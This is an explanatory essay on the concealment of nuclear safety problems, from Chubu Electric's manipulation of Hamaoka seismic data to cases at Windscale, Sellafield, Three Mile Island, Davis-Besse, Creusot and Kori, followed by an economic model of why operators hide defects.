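According to Chubu's *Report on Inappropriateness in the Formulation of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, submitted on 31 March 2026, from 2012 at the latest its staff had in fact had many sets of 20 waves calculated for a case and then picked the set they preferred. In the company's example, combining ten values of one random number with ten of another gives 100 sets, or 2,000 waves. The NRA saw only one set. The contractor's reports left out the rejected sets, so Chubu could not reconstruct how its staff had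 chosen.

In 2018 the staff began to choose the wave first. That May, the NRA had told Chubu to include an earthquake on A-17, a fault with no trace at the surface that lies close to the plant and would rupture towards it. The NRA also wanted the company to assume that earthquakes near the site could start at a shallower depth than 8 kilometres, and Chubu moved the limit to 5. According to Chubu's report, the staff then proceeded roughly as follows:

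1. They looked at the representative waves of the existing sets, perhaps 100 of them, and found none suitable.
2. They entered all the individual waves into a spreadsheet and kept those that stayed within the company's existing design spectrum.
3. They plotted these waves and chose one.
4. They searched the other waves for 19 that would make the chosen wave the closest to the average, and presented the 20 as a set.

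The staff skipped the first step for some earthquakes in which a rupture of the plate boundary also set off a neighbouring fault, because they expected very strong shaking. They kept waves that did not exceed the design spectrum by much, for example by no more than 10 per cent. Before adopting a wave, they checked it with the colleagues responsible for the earthquake design of the equipment and buildings. The strength of the equipment could therefore influence the estimate that was supposed to determine how strong the equipment must be.

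Kamisawa guesses that Chubu wanted to avoid going far above 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 gal vertically. His figures for the A-17 earthquake, 1,115 gal in the stronger horizontal direction and 535 gal vertically, are consistent with this. The company's own account of filtering waves through its design spectrum also supports his guess. Jiji Press' *Hamaoka Plant May Have Underestimated Expected Earthquake* (2026) reports that Tetsuya Toyoda, the head of the nuclear division, conceded at a press conference in January 2026 that there had probably been an intention to make the shaking smaller.

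### How picking a set lowers the estimate

An invented example shows how much staff can gain without altering any wave. Suppose each simulated wave is described only by its peak acceleration, and these peaks follow a bell curve with a true mean of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of s = 200 gal.

The average of 20 waves varies much less than a single wave. Its spread is s/√20, or about 0.22s, which is 45 gal here. An honest engineer who calculates one set will therefore usually get an average between 955 and 1,045 gal, and that average is as likely to be too high as too low.

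Now suppose the engineer calculates 100 sets and submits the one with the lowest average. The lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. Here that is 2.5 × 0.22s, or about 0.56s, so the submitted average would be near 890 gal. Every wave in the set is genuine, and the representative wave is the one closest to the set's average. A reviewer who repeated the calculation with the same random numbers would get the same result.

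Choosing the wave first allows a much larger reduction. If the engineer built a set from the 20 weakest of the 2,000 waves, its average would be about 2.7s below the true mean.

| What the engineer submits (invented figures) | Average of the set |
|---|---|
| The only set calculated | About 1,000 gal, give or take 45 |
| The lowest of 100 sets | About 890 gal |
| The 20 weakest of 2,000 waves | About 470 gal |

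The waves in the last set would hardly differ from one another, which would look odd, so a careful cheat would choose a less extreme set. Real waves are also harder to manipulate than single numbers, because a wave that is weak for one kind of structure may be strong for another.

The example cannot show how far Chubu's figures were too low. Chubu wrote in March 2026 that it had not yet established what a proper calculation would give. Some of the selected waves may have differed little from waves chosen honestly, but Chubu's staff had removed the means of checking.

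### How many of the 225 cases were improper

In its March report, Chubu confirmed that staff had picked among sets in at least 105 cases and had chosen the wave first in at least three. It could not classify 77 others from the contractor's documents. Employees told investigators they had chosen the wave first in about 80 cases, so the true number is probably far higher than three. In the remaining 40 cases, Chubu wrote, staff had reused the random numbers from a related earthquake model to keep the two consistent.

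On 14 September 2026, the committee of outside lawyers that Chubu had set up in January to investigate published much higher figures. It found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language article *Report Confirms Falsified Earthquake Assessment at Japanese Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that the committee could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived.

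The two counts measure slightly different things. Even if all 77 unresolved cases in the March report were improper, the total would be only 185, so the committee must have objected to at least 23 of the 40 cases that Chubu had attributed to consistency between models. Reusing random numbers can be sensible, but if the original wave was hand-picked, reusing its numbers carries that selection into the related cases. Those cases also did not follow the procedure that Chubu had described to the NRA.

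Poor record-keeping made the manipulation easier and later hampered the investigators. Chubu's staff gave the contractor instructions in meetings and emails rather than in a written specification. A small group reviewed the choice of waves without writing down its reasons. The company had stricter procedures for designing reactor equipment, but did not apply them to the ground-motion estimate because it regarded the estimate as a premise of the design.

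Chubu also searched for similar misconduct in the rest of its application for Unit 4. By March its staff had compared about 44,000 pages of application documents with the underlying technical reports and had found no discrepancies in the analyses, though they had not finished checking the ground motion. This is only modest reassurance, because the groups that wrote the documents did the comparison themselves, and colleagues from other groups had yet to repeat it. The company also acknowledged that such a search cannot detect fraud that left no trace in the reports.

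### Objections inside the company

Some of Chubu's engineers had seen the problem years earlier. In August 2018, someone in the civil engineering department pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not explain how the company selected its representative waves. Others later questioned the practice of choosing the wave first and wanted the NRA to be told what the staff were really doing, but the department did not change the documents.

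Two employees' warnings, in 2019 and 2021, went further, but senior management dismissed both, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Satoru Katsuno, Chubu's president in 2019, had heard that the company did not intend to respond properly to the 2019 warning. The committee did not find that he had actively approved this, but thought he should have been more careful.

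Chubu also had a check designed for roughly this purpose. In June 2018, after the NRA complained that evidence was missing from the company's documents, Chubu appointed experienced specialists to examine them. These specialists came from outside the group that calculated the ground motion. But no rule required the person who approved a document to confirm that staff had dealt with the specialists' comments.

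### Pressure over the delay

The committee found no evidence that executives had ordered the misconduct, but it did find that Katsuno and other executives had reprimanded staff from 2017 because the review was taking so long. Jiji Press' *"Management Reprimanded Staff over Screening Delay"* quotes complaints that progress was completely different from what the engineers had forecast and that the company was not making enough effort. The committee thought the reprimands had encouraged staff to withhold anything that might prompt further questions from the NRA.

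The executives had good reason to be impatient because the plant was idle, and managers in many companies complain about missed deadlines. But the engineers could not control how long the NRA took to ask its questions, only how many questions their results prompted. A wave that exceeded the design spectrum would have prompted many.

Management pressure cannot fully explain the manipulation. Staff were already picking among sets by 2012, two years before the first application and five years before the reprimands the committee described. Pressure is a more plausible explanation for 2018, when the NRA's new demands threatened to undo earlier work and staff began choosing the wave first.

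The committee also said that some people at Chubu tended to brush aside objections that stood in the way of an important goal, and believed they were doing the right thing. It called this the staff's own "theory of justification". *Reading the Investigation Report on the Hamaoka Case* (Wakasugi, 2026), a blog post by a software engineer, lists further causes from the committee's report, including executives' poor understanding of the NRA's review and a system in which misconduct was unlikely to come to light.

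### Rewriting data during the inquiry

The NRA learned of the manipulation from an external tip in February 2025. On 15 May its secretariat told Chubu that it wanted to examine how the company had set the ground motion, and they first met six days later. After that meeting, Chubu staff told the company's president that they could answer the NRA's questions on technical grounds. They did not mention any misconduct.

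At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the NRA asked to see the contractor's original reports and documents showing what Chubu had told the contractor to do. This request led the civil engineering department to admit to Chubu's compliance office in late November that the reports mentioned many sets of waves and that it had no reasonable explanation. The president heard about the problem on 2 December, and Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December. The NRA suspended its review, and Chubu made the case public on 5 January 2026.

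The NRA's inspectors later found that the misconduct had continued during these meetings. After May 2025, staff retroactively collected and rewrote data related to the selection, affecting 69 of the 225 cases. The inspectors also found that staff had sometimes picked from far more waves than the 2,000 in the company's example. Nuclear Engineering International reports selections from nearly 30,000. Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, said in July that he suspected a cover-up and sensed "malicious intent".

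Chubu's March report gives a chronology of the company's dealings with the NRA in 2025 that does not mention any rewriting. The people who prepared the report may not have known about the rewriting, since the company was still investigating its civil engineering department. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) adds that Chubu had kept almost no records from when it set the ground motion.

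### Withdrawal and the improvement plan

On the day the committee's report came out, Chubu announced that it would withdraw its applications for Units 3 and 4. This set back the restart that its staff had tried to speed up. Katsuno, by then the chairman, and Kingo Hayashi, the president, resigned at the end of September. Hayashi said the company would apply again after reforming itself, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). In October the company announced a special loss of 380 billion yen, according to *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026).

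The industry ministry ordered Chubu to improve its operations on 6 November. The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations* reports that the company had also falsified documents about dismantling Units 1 and 2 and overcharged electricity customers. Chubu submitted its improvement plan on 26 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan to Industry Minister* (2026) reports that the plan contains 36 measures under 12 headings and that an outside committee will check whether the company carries them out.

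Chubu also took action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay voluntarily, and a former head of the civil engineering department must return half of two years' salary, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). Hayashi received no penalty because the company had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

It is less clear what the NRA will do differently. Kamisawa argues that it should at least have checked the supporting data and how Chubu produced them. The NRA commissioner Sugiyama (2026) told a nuclear industry audience in his *JANSI Annual Conference 2026* address that he personally considered it unrealistic to review applications on the assumption that they contain false information. In his view, productive technical discussion depends on mutual trust, and a review becomes difficult once the regulator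 starts to think about deception.

His argument is stronger against treating every applicant as a suspect than against asking for original files. The NRA could request the contractor's reports in every review without accusing anyone. It could also require operators to fix their random numbers in advance or hand over every set they calculate. Either rule would make it much harder to pick a favourable set unnoticed. An industry body, ATENA (2026), is compiling a standard process for setting the design basis ground motion, which could include such rules.

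Having the regulator repeat the calculation would be more expensive and might not help. NRA staff would have reproduced Chubu's favourable result if they had used its random numbers, though with new ones they might have noticed that Chubu's waves were consistently weaker than theirs. *Regulator Urged to Run Its Own Analysis* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, reports that an opposition member of parliament asked the NRA on 24 November to run such independent analyses, but it declined.

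## Concealment in Britain, the United States, France and South Korea

People in Britain, the United States, France and South Korea hid nuclear safety problems, even though these countries have had most or all of three safeguards against concealment: free newspapers, independent courts and a regulator that can close a plant. Soviet control of the press and the Japanese regulator's closeness to the companies it supervised may therefore not fully explain why people in those countries hid so much.

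### The Penney report on the Windscale fire

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors that made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bomb. In each reactor, fans blew air through a stack of graphite and uranium and up a tall chimney. Radiation caused energy to build up in the graphite, so staff had to release it periodically by heating the stack. In October 1957, during one of these operations, one of the reactors, Pile No. 1, caught fire.

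The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (2024). Chernobyl released roughly a thousand times as much. The authorities banned milk from 17 farms and later from an area of 500 square kilometres, so the public knew about the fire within days. Even so, a member of parliament complained on 29 October that local people had gone many hours without proper information (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1957).

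Sir William Penney, one of the heads of the British nuclear programme, led an inquiry that interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October. He concluded that staff had reheated the graphite too soon and too rapidly. He praised their firefighting but strongly criticised technical and organisational deficiencies at the site. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, thought the report was honest to the point of "ruthlessness", according to Nuclear Engineering International, and kept it secret. Officials then tried to recover every copy.

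On 8 November, Macmillan told the House of Commons that he wanted to provide "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He presented a White Paper, an official government statement, that included what he called a "less technical version" of Penney's report. The original became public only in January 1988, 30 years later.

Macmillan was negotiating with the United States to resume nuclear cooperation. Richard Wakeford, the editor of the journal that later reprinted the report, says Macmillan feared that the failings described in the report could put the negotiations at risk (Davies, 2017, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*). The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, gave a similar explanation in 1988. But the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that the government had shared information from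 the original inquiry with an American atomic energy team, so Macmillan may have been more worried about American politicians and newspapers than about American engineers.

The Authority's role is unclear. Nuclear Engineering International says the Authority wanted to publish the whole report, while the Los Angeles Times says Macmillan ordered the rewriting after some of the Authority's members raised concerns. Both accounts may be right if the members disagreed.

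The White Paper was selective rather than false. A minister said in January 1988 that the newly released papers contained nothing new about the fire's causes or effects (Hansard, 1988), and Nuclear Engineering International describes the White Paper's summary of the findings on the cause as faithful. But the full report describes the dangers more vividly. Before using water on the fire, staff had to consider that it might cause a hydrogen explosion or an unplanned criticality. If they let the graphite get much hotter, the whole pile might ignite.

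In his introduction to the White Paper, Macmillan blamed the fire partly on poor instruments and partly on errors of judgement by unnamed staff. Journalists looked for the culprits and named at least one man who had been absent throughout. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's historian, later concluded that the accident had become inevitable and that the staff had acted with outstanding courage. Their written instructions for the heating were a memo of less than a hundred words. Like the Soviet delegation in Vienna in 1986, the British government drew attention to the operators and away from the organisation that had left them poorly equipped.

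Nobody was in a position to correct the official account of the 1957 Windscale fire. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan admitted to the Commons that virtually all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in one way or another. Britain set up an independent inspectorate, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, only after the fire.

### Copied measurements at Sellafield

By the 1990s, the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) ran the same site, by then called Sellafield. One of its plants made MOX fuel, a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides pressed into pellets. A machine measured the diameter of every pellet, and workers then measured a small sample by hand. Some workers skipped the hand measurements and copied old results into new spreadsheets.

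BNFL reported the falsification to the NII in September 1999 and stopped production on 12 September, according to the European Parliament (2000). The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan source, reports that the inspectorate traced the practice to 1996 and implicated four of the plant's five shifts. The workers had therefore deceived customers, and apparently managers, for about three years.

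The NII could not establish a motive. According to Nuclear Engineering International's coverage of the NII's February 2000 report, the inspectors pointed to tedious work, a badly designed workplace and a computer system that was easy to manipulate. They blamed a "systematic management failure" for letting it happen. They judged the fuel safe because the automatic check had already covered every pellet. This may be why the workers thought the manual check pointless, just as TEPCO's engineers thought it pointless to report harmless cracks.

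The first reports said that the problem did not affect fuel that BNFL was already shipping to Kansai Electric in Japan, and an investigation seemed to confirm this, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *BNFL starts again*. But in May 2000 a British minister told parliament that four of the affected fuel assemblies were in Japan (Hansard (2000)). BNFL may simply not have checked thoroughly before it reassured its customer. Kansai refused to use the fuel, and BNFL eventually had to ship it back to Britain.

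BNFL dismissed several workers, and its chief executive had to leave. The World Socialist Web Site (2000) credits the *Independent*, a British newspaper, with exposing the scandal.

### Leak tests at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979. For months before the accident, staff had been falsifying tests of how much cooling water was leaking from the reactor. The operator, Metropolitan Edison, had to shut the reactor down if leaks from unidentified sources exceeded a set limit and staff could not reduce them.

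Staff calculated the leak by comparing the amount of water in the system at the start and end of a test and allowing for any they had added. An operator could easily cheat by secretly adding more. In a hypothetical test where 120 gallons escape in an hour, the leak is 2 gallons a minute. If the operator adds 90 gallons during that hour without recording it, the system seems to have lost only 30, and the calculated leak falls to half a gallon a minute. TEPCO's staff later used the same principle when they pumped air into a leaking containment.

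Harold Hartman, a former control room operator, alleged that staff had manipulated the results. The NRC referred the matter to the Justice Department in April 1980, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert's *Legal History of Three Mile Island*. A grand jury indicted the company on 11 charges in November 1983 and found that the falsification had lasted from October 1978 until the day of the accident (Three Mile Island Alert, *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*).

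Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one count and did not contest six others, as an NRC document confirms. The ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984* reports that the company paid $45,000 in penalties and set up a $1 million fund for emergency planning in nearby towns. Cleaning up Unit 2 cost an estimated $1 billion.

The meltdown began with an equipment failure and a valve that stuck open, and the hidden leak did not cause it. But the reactor might not have been running that morning if the company had shut it down for repairs, as the rules required.

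Prosecutors also gave the case a second review, which it might not have received from the regulator alone. Three Mile Island Alert says the NRC had found no evidence of criminal conduct. The Justice Department asked the NRC to pause its own investigation during the criminal case. After the plea, the commissioners told their investigators not to repeat work on matters the court had settled.

### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

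Staff at Davis-Besse, a FirstEnergy plant in Ohio, withheld information, and this brought the plant closer to an accident. The lid of its reactor vessel, called the head, is thick carbon steel, and metal tubes for the control rods pass through it. The cooling water contains boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons. If a tube cracks, water seeps out and evaporates, and the concentrated acid it leaves behind can eat into the steel.

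In August 2001, after inspectors found cracked tubes at other plants, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their own tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. That autumn, its employees assured the NRC that earlier inspections had been good enough to justify waiting. But deposits of boric acid had covered parts of the reactor head and prevented a full examination.

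NRC staff had drafted an order that would have forced the reactor to close, but they reached a compromise with FirstEnergy that let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. The agency's leaders disputed that. Either way, the NRC relied on false information, so it is hard to know what its staff would have done with the truth.

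In March 2002, workers repairing the tubes found a cavity about the size of a football. The acid had eaten through all of the carbon steel, about 17 centimetres, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. If the lining had burst, water would have poured out of the reactor, and the emergency cooling system would have had to prevent a meltdown.

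The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, the largest fine in the agency's history, and said the central problem was that the company had not given it complete information (NRC (2006)). In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects so that prosecutors would defer a criminal case. The subsidiary admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that the company could not pass either sum on to its customers.

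The $28 million was about 3 per cent of FirstEnergy's annual income of $878 million. Dennis Kucinich, a congressman from Ohio, called it "a slap on the wrist" and complained that prosecutors had charged only mid-level staff (The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*). The repairs and the investigation probably hurt the company more, since they kept the reactor shut for two years.

Prosecutors charged two former FirstEnergy employees and a contractor. A court sentenced one of the employees, David Geisen, to four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) describes the other employee, the engineer Andrew Siemaszko, as the whistleblower in the case, but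 a jury later convicted him too.

### Manufacturing files at the Creusot forge

In France, the faulty records came from a supplier, the Creusot forge in Burgundy, which made large steel parts for reactors, including vessels and steam generators. The forge belonged to Areva, a state-controlled nuclear company, and its main French customer was Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the country's reactors.

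In late 2014, Areva found that the steel of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville was abnormal. ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator, asked for a review of the forge's work, and at the end of 2015 told Areva to take the review back to at least 2004. On 25 April 2016, Areva reported irregularities in the files of about 400 parts made since 1965, and about 50 of these parts seemed to be in use in French reactors. The files contained inconsistencies, changes or omissions in the manufacturing details or test results.

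Some of these may have been honest mistakes. Areva said in May 2016 that staff may have falsified some of the documents, and it began to review 6,000 files, according to De Clercq. During the review, the count for EDF's working reactors rose from 80 in June to 87 in the list published in ASN's *Areva NP’s Creusot Forge Plant*. The 2016 investigations identified 89 in all, according to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017).

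The irregularities had gone unreported for up to 51 years. The motive is also uncertain, though a forge that finds a fault in a very large piece of steel may have to scrap it and start again. Areva said in July 2016 that its analysis had not cast doubt on the strength of any part (NucNet), and French and foreign regulators saw no safety risk. But they could not treat the files as reliable evidence that the parts were safe, so engineers had to reassess the affected parts.

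ASN checked the known irregularities before it let each reactor restart, and later required a review of every file for the parts concerned before any restart. In late 2016 it also led an inspection of the forge with regulators from the United States, Britain, Canada, China and Finland, described in ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant*. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation that December.

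### Twelve minutes without power at Kori

Kori Unit 1, near Busan, was South Korea's oldest reactor. On 9 February 2012, during a refuelling shutdown, a worker's mistake in a test cut the plant off from the electricity grid. One of its two emergency diesel generators was out of service for maintenance, and the other failed to start. For 12 minutes the plant had no power to cool its fuel, according to Laka's *Loss of shutdown cooling due to station blackout during refueling outage*, which lists the event at level 2 on the international scale for nuclear events.

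The water in the reactor warmed from 36.9 to 58.3 degrees Celsius (Takano, writing for CNIC). At that rate it would have reached 100 degrees about 23 minutes later. Staff restored the power well before that, and nobody was harmed.

World Nuclear News' *Kim resigns over Kori* reports that the reactor's manager decided to hide the blackout even though the law required him to notify the regulator. The regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, found out more than a month later. South Korea had made it independent only the previous October, in response to Fukushima. The manager was about to move to the company's head office, according to *Korean nuclear plant systematically covered up power glitch*, an archived news report. He may have feared for his promotion, but the planned move is only circumstantial evidence of that.

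The company dismissed him in March, and its president resigned in April. On 30 May, prosecutors indicted five senior engineers (The Korea Times' *5 engineers indicted for attempting to cover up blackout at nuclear plant* (2012)). The reactor restarted in August, after an IAEA mission had inspected it and the company had spent about a month seeking local residents' support (World Nuclear News' *Power shortage prompts Kori 1 restart*).

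### What open institutions changed

These cases show that operators can conceal problems in democracies, even when the regulator has the power to shut them down. The NRC could have closed Davis-Besse and had drafted the order to do so. The cases cannot show how common concealment is, because only exposed cases are known. A country with a free press may even appear to have more concealment because more of it is exposed.

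| Case | Who hid it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym explosion, Soviet Union | The state | About 32 years |
| Penney report, Britain | The prime minister | 30 years |
| Criticality at Fukushima Daiichi 3, Japan | Plant operators, then the company | 28 years |
| Fuel measurements, Sellafield | Production workers | About 3 years |
| Leak tests, Three Mile Island | Plant staff | 18 months at most |
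| Reactor head, Davis-Besse | Engineers and managers | About half a year |
| Manufacturing files, Creusot | Staff at the forge | Up to 51 years |
| Power loss, Kori | The reactor's manager | Just over a month |

Open institutions probably shortened some of these episodes, but how long they lasted also depended on the type of evidence. Workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse as soon as they repaired the reactor head, whereas the Creusot files could stay in an archive for decades without anyone comparing them with the original test results.

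The British and Soviet secrets of 1957 lasted about equally long, but the Soviet one was much larger. Prime Minister Macmillan hid an unflattering report on the reactor fire, but people in Cumbria knew that the fire had happened and that their milk might be contaminated, and their representatives could question him about it. Many people around Kyshtym had to leave their homes without learning why.

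Independent courts made the biggest difference to punishment. American prosecutors brought criminal cases against two operators, and Korean prosecutors charged senior engineers within four months of the blackout. In Japan, TEPCO seemed likely to escape punishment for its older falsifications because the time limit had passed. But the American penalties were small for companies of that size, and most of the individuals charged were not senior executives. Nobody in Britain was punished for withholding the Penney report.

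These cases also left a better public record than the Soviet ones. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with FirstEnergy is public because the company filed it with the American financial regulator. ASN published its list of irregularities while the review was still going on. Comparable Soviet documents became public only after the political system had begun to collapse, some of them decades later.

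None of this stopped people from deciding to hide something in the first place. The manager at Kori had a legal duty to report the blackout and worked in a country where newspapers and prosecutors were likely to pursue him if it came out. FirstEnergy's staff answered to a regulator that could close their plant. The prospect of exposure can deter concealment, but it also gives people more to lose by reporting honestly, and Macmillan kept the Penney report secret because he expected people to read it.

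## Why an operator that wants safety still hides defects

An operator that finds a defect can report it and pay a fairly predictable amount now, or hide it and accept a small chance of paying far more later. A simple model of this choice has six quantities. Reporting costs the operator C, mainly in lost sales while the reactor is shut down for repairs. An unreported defect causes an accident with probability q, which costs the operator Lo and society as a whole Ls. Someone discovers the concealment with probability p, and the operator then pays a penalty F.

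An operator that minimises its expected costs hides the defect when

C > qLo + pF.

Society bears the whole loss from an accident, so it wants the repair when

qLs > C.

In this invented example, C is $40 million, Lo is $10 billion, Ls is $200 billion, F is $100 million and p is 5 per cent. C is about what a large American reactor earns from five weeks of electricity sales, and the penalty, F, is about three times what FirstEnergy paid in fines and settlements over Davis-Besse.

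The expected penalty is then 5, so the operator hides the defect if 10,000q + 5 is less than 40, which means q is below 0.0035, or about 1 in 290. Society wants the repair when q is above 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Between these values, the operator hides a defect that society wants repaired. If q is 0.001, for example, hiding costs the operator 15 on average and reporting costs it 40, but hiding exposes society to an expected loss of 200.

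This operator wants a safe reactor. Even with no regulator to punish it, it would shut down to repair any defect with more than a 1 in 250 chance of causing an accident. It hides less dangerous defects because an accident would cause it only a twentieth of the loss that society would suffer. Its loss is smaller because a company cannot lose more than it owns and may never pay for the harm to its neighbours. The American insurance pool reduces the operator's loss (Lo) further, because the owners of other reactors share the bill.

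To close the gap with penalties alone, a regulator would have to raise F from 100 to 760, or discover 38 per cent of concealments instead of 5. Lowering the cost of reporting would also help. If a rule like the American code for cracks reduced C to 10, the operator would hide only defects with a q below 0.0005.

### Errors of judgement and lessons for other plants

The operator has to estimate q itself, and if it hides the defect, nobody outside checks the estimate. Suppose two defects each have a true q of 0.004, which is high enough that reporting both is in the operator's interest. If its engineers estimate q at 0.002 for the first and 0.006 for the second, they are right on average, but the operator hides the first defect and reports only the second.

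Hidden defects therefore tend to be more dangerous than the people hiding them believe, even if those people are competent and unbiased. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, which Milgrom (1981) analysed in *Good News and Bad News*. The highest bidder is more likely to have overestimated the prize's value, so winners who trust their own estimates pay too much on average.

Hiding a defect also keeps other plants from learning about it. In the example with a q of 0.001, repairing one reactor saves society 200 in expected losses at a cost of 40, a net gain of 160. If ten sister reactors have the same defect and would repair it after a warning, a report that leads to all eleven repairs is worth 1,760 to society. The operator considers little of this beyond the harm it would suffer if an accident elsewhere turned the public against nuclear power. It may also fear that p will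 rise with every company it tells. RBMK operators never heard about the Leningrad accident, and the Shika staff never heard about TEPCO's slipping control rods, so neither group got this kind of warning.

### How one concealment leads to the next

Once an operator has hidden a defect, it has more to lose from a later honest report, which can expose the earlier concealment. Suppose the report exposes every earlier concealment and the operator receives a penalty of 100 for each. If the operator keeps hiding defects instead, there is only a 5 per cent chance that it will be discovered and face all the old penalties plus a new one.

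| Earlier concealments | Cost of reporting now | The operator hides the defect if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.0035 |
| One | 140 | 0.0130 |
| Two | 240 | 0.0225 |
| Three | 340 | 0.0320 |

A crack with a q of 0.003 this year may grow until its q is 0.01. An operator with a clean record would report it at that point, but one that hid it this year would keep hiding it, even though society's expected loss has risen to 2,000. Hiding the crack at first saved the operator a few weeks of sales, but it can lead to a risk that the operator would never have accepted at the start.

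This lock-in fits several Japanese cases. TEPCO painted the clamps on a cracked spray pipe black, and years later it gave a false date for the crack. Chubu's staff rewrote data after the regulator began asking questions. The accident at Tokai gave Hokuriku a reason to disclose its own accident at Shika, but an honest report would also have exposed the records it had falsified.

An operator should find it easier to stop hiding defects when admitting past concealments would do it less harm. When TEPCO made its admissions in 2007, it faced little legal risk and could expect other companies to be embarrassed too. That may have made honesty easier, although the regulator's order to search old records is enough to explain the admissions.

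### Costs to managers and engineers

Individuals within a company make these decisions, and a plant manager weighs his own losses, which can differ greatly from the company's. Suppose reporting a defect would lower his chance of a promotion worth $200,000 to him by 50 percentage points, costing him $100,000 on average. If he hides the defect, he has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and losing his job, which he values at $1 million. That risk costs him $50,000 on average. A serious accident would cost him $3 million.

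The manager then hides the defect if q is below about 0.017, or 1 in 60. That is nearly five times the company's threshold, so he hides defects that its shareholders would want him to report. He has even less reason to report them if he expects to change posts before an accident is likely. This may have applied to the manager at Kori, who was about to move to head office.

An engineer or contractor may gain little from keeping the reactor running, but may lose a job or a customer by going over the manager's head. Executives can increase this risk without asking anyone to hide anything, as Chubu's executives did when they reprimanded staff about the slow review of Hamaoka.

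### Commercial, reputational and political motives

Commercial motives mainly raise C. FirstEnergy wanted to keep Davis-Besse running until its planned shutdown, and Hokuriku wanted to start building a second reactor at Shika on time. In both cases, the cost of honesty would come soon and was easy to estimate.

Reputation affects both C, what an operator loses by reporting a defect, and F, what it loses if caught hiding one. Fear of a public outcry, one of TEPCO's stated motives, raises C, but a company caught hiding a crack loses more of its reputation than one that reported it. When TEPCO was caught, it also lost output from all 17 of its reactors, which its engineers probably never expected.

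Governments have political reasons to keep quiet, and they can also influence the chance of exposure (p) and the punishment that follows (F). Macmillan's negotiations with the United States made publishing the Penney report more politically damaging. Soviet officials who classified an accident could expect little exposure at home and no punishment from the state that had ordered the secrecy.

State ownership brings an operator's loss from an accident (Lo) closer to society's (Ls) only if the people who make the decisions bear the state's losses. The Soviet state owned the reactors and had to resettle and treat the victims of an accident, so its loss should have been close to society's. Under the model, this should have given it a stronger reason than a private company to repair defects. But ministries and design institutes made the decisions. They would bear only part of the loss from an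 accident, and could lose prestige or miss production targets by admitting a defect.

### Why outsiders do not treat silence as bad news

If operators have clear reasons to hide bad findings, regulators could assume the worst whenever an operator is silent, which in theory would force operators to disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep the number to himself but may not lie about it. If he promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have promised seven and charged more. If he promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to state the exact number.

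Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, outsiders will assume each silent student has the average of the remaining grades, 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then does better by revealing their grade, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, and the process repeats down to the lowest grade.

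Milgrom reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which a salesman or a regulated company chooses what data to show a customer or a regulator. The customer or regulator does best to be extremely sceptical about anything missing. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The seller shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. A regulator given a very long safety file could reason the same way.

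A regulator can be sceptical in this way without treating operators as liars, which the Japanese commissioner Sugiyama thought would make technical discussion impossible. In these models nobody lies, and the audience only draws conclusions from what is missing. But Milgrom pointed out that his result depends on the audience being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which a regulator usually cannot do.

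Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that investors often do not know whether a manager has anything to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

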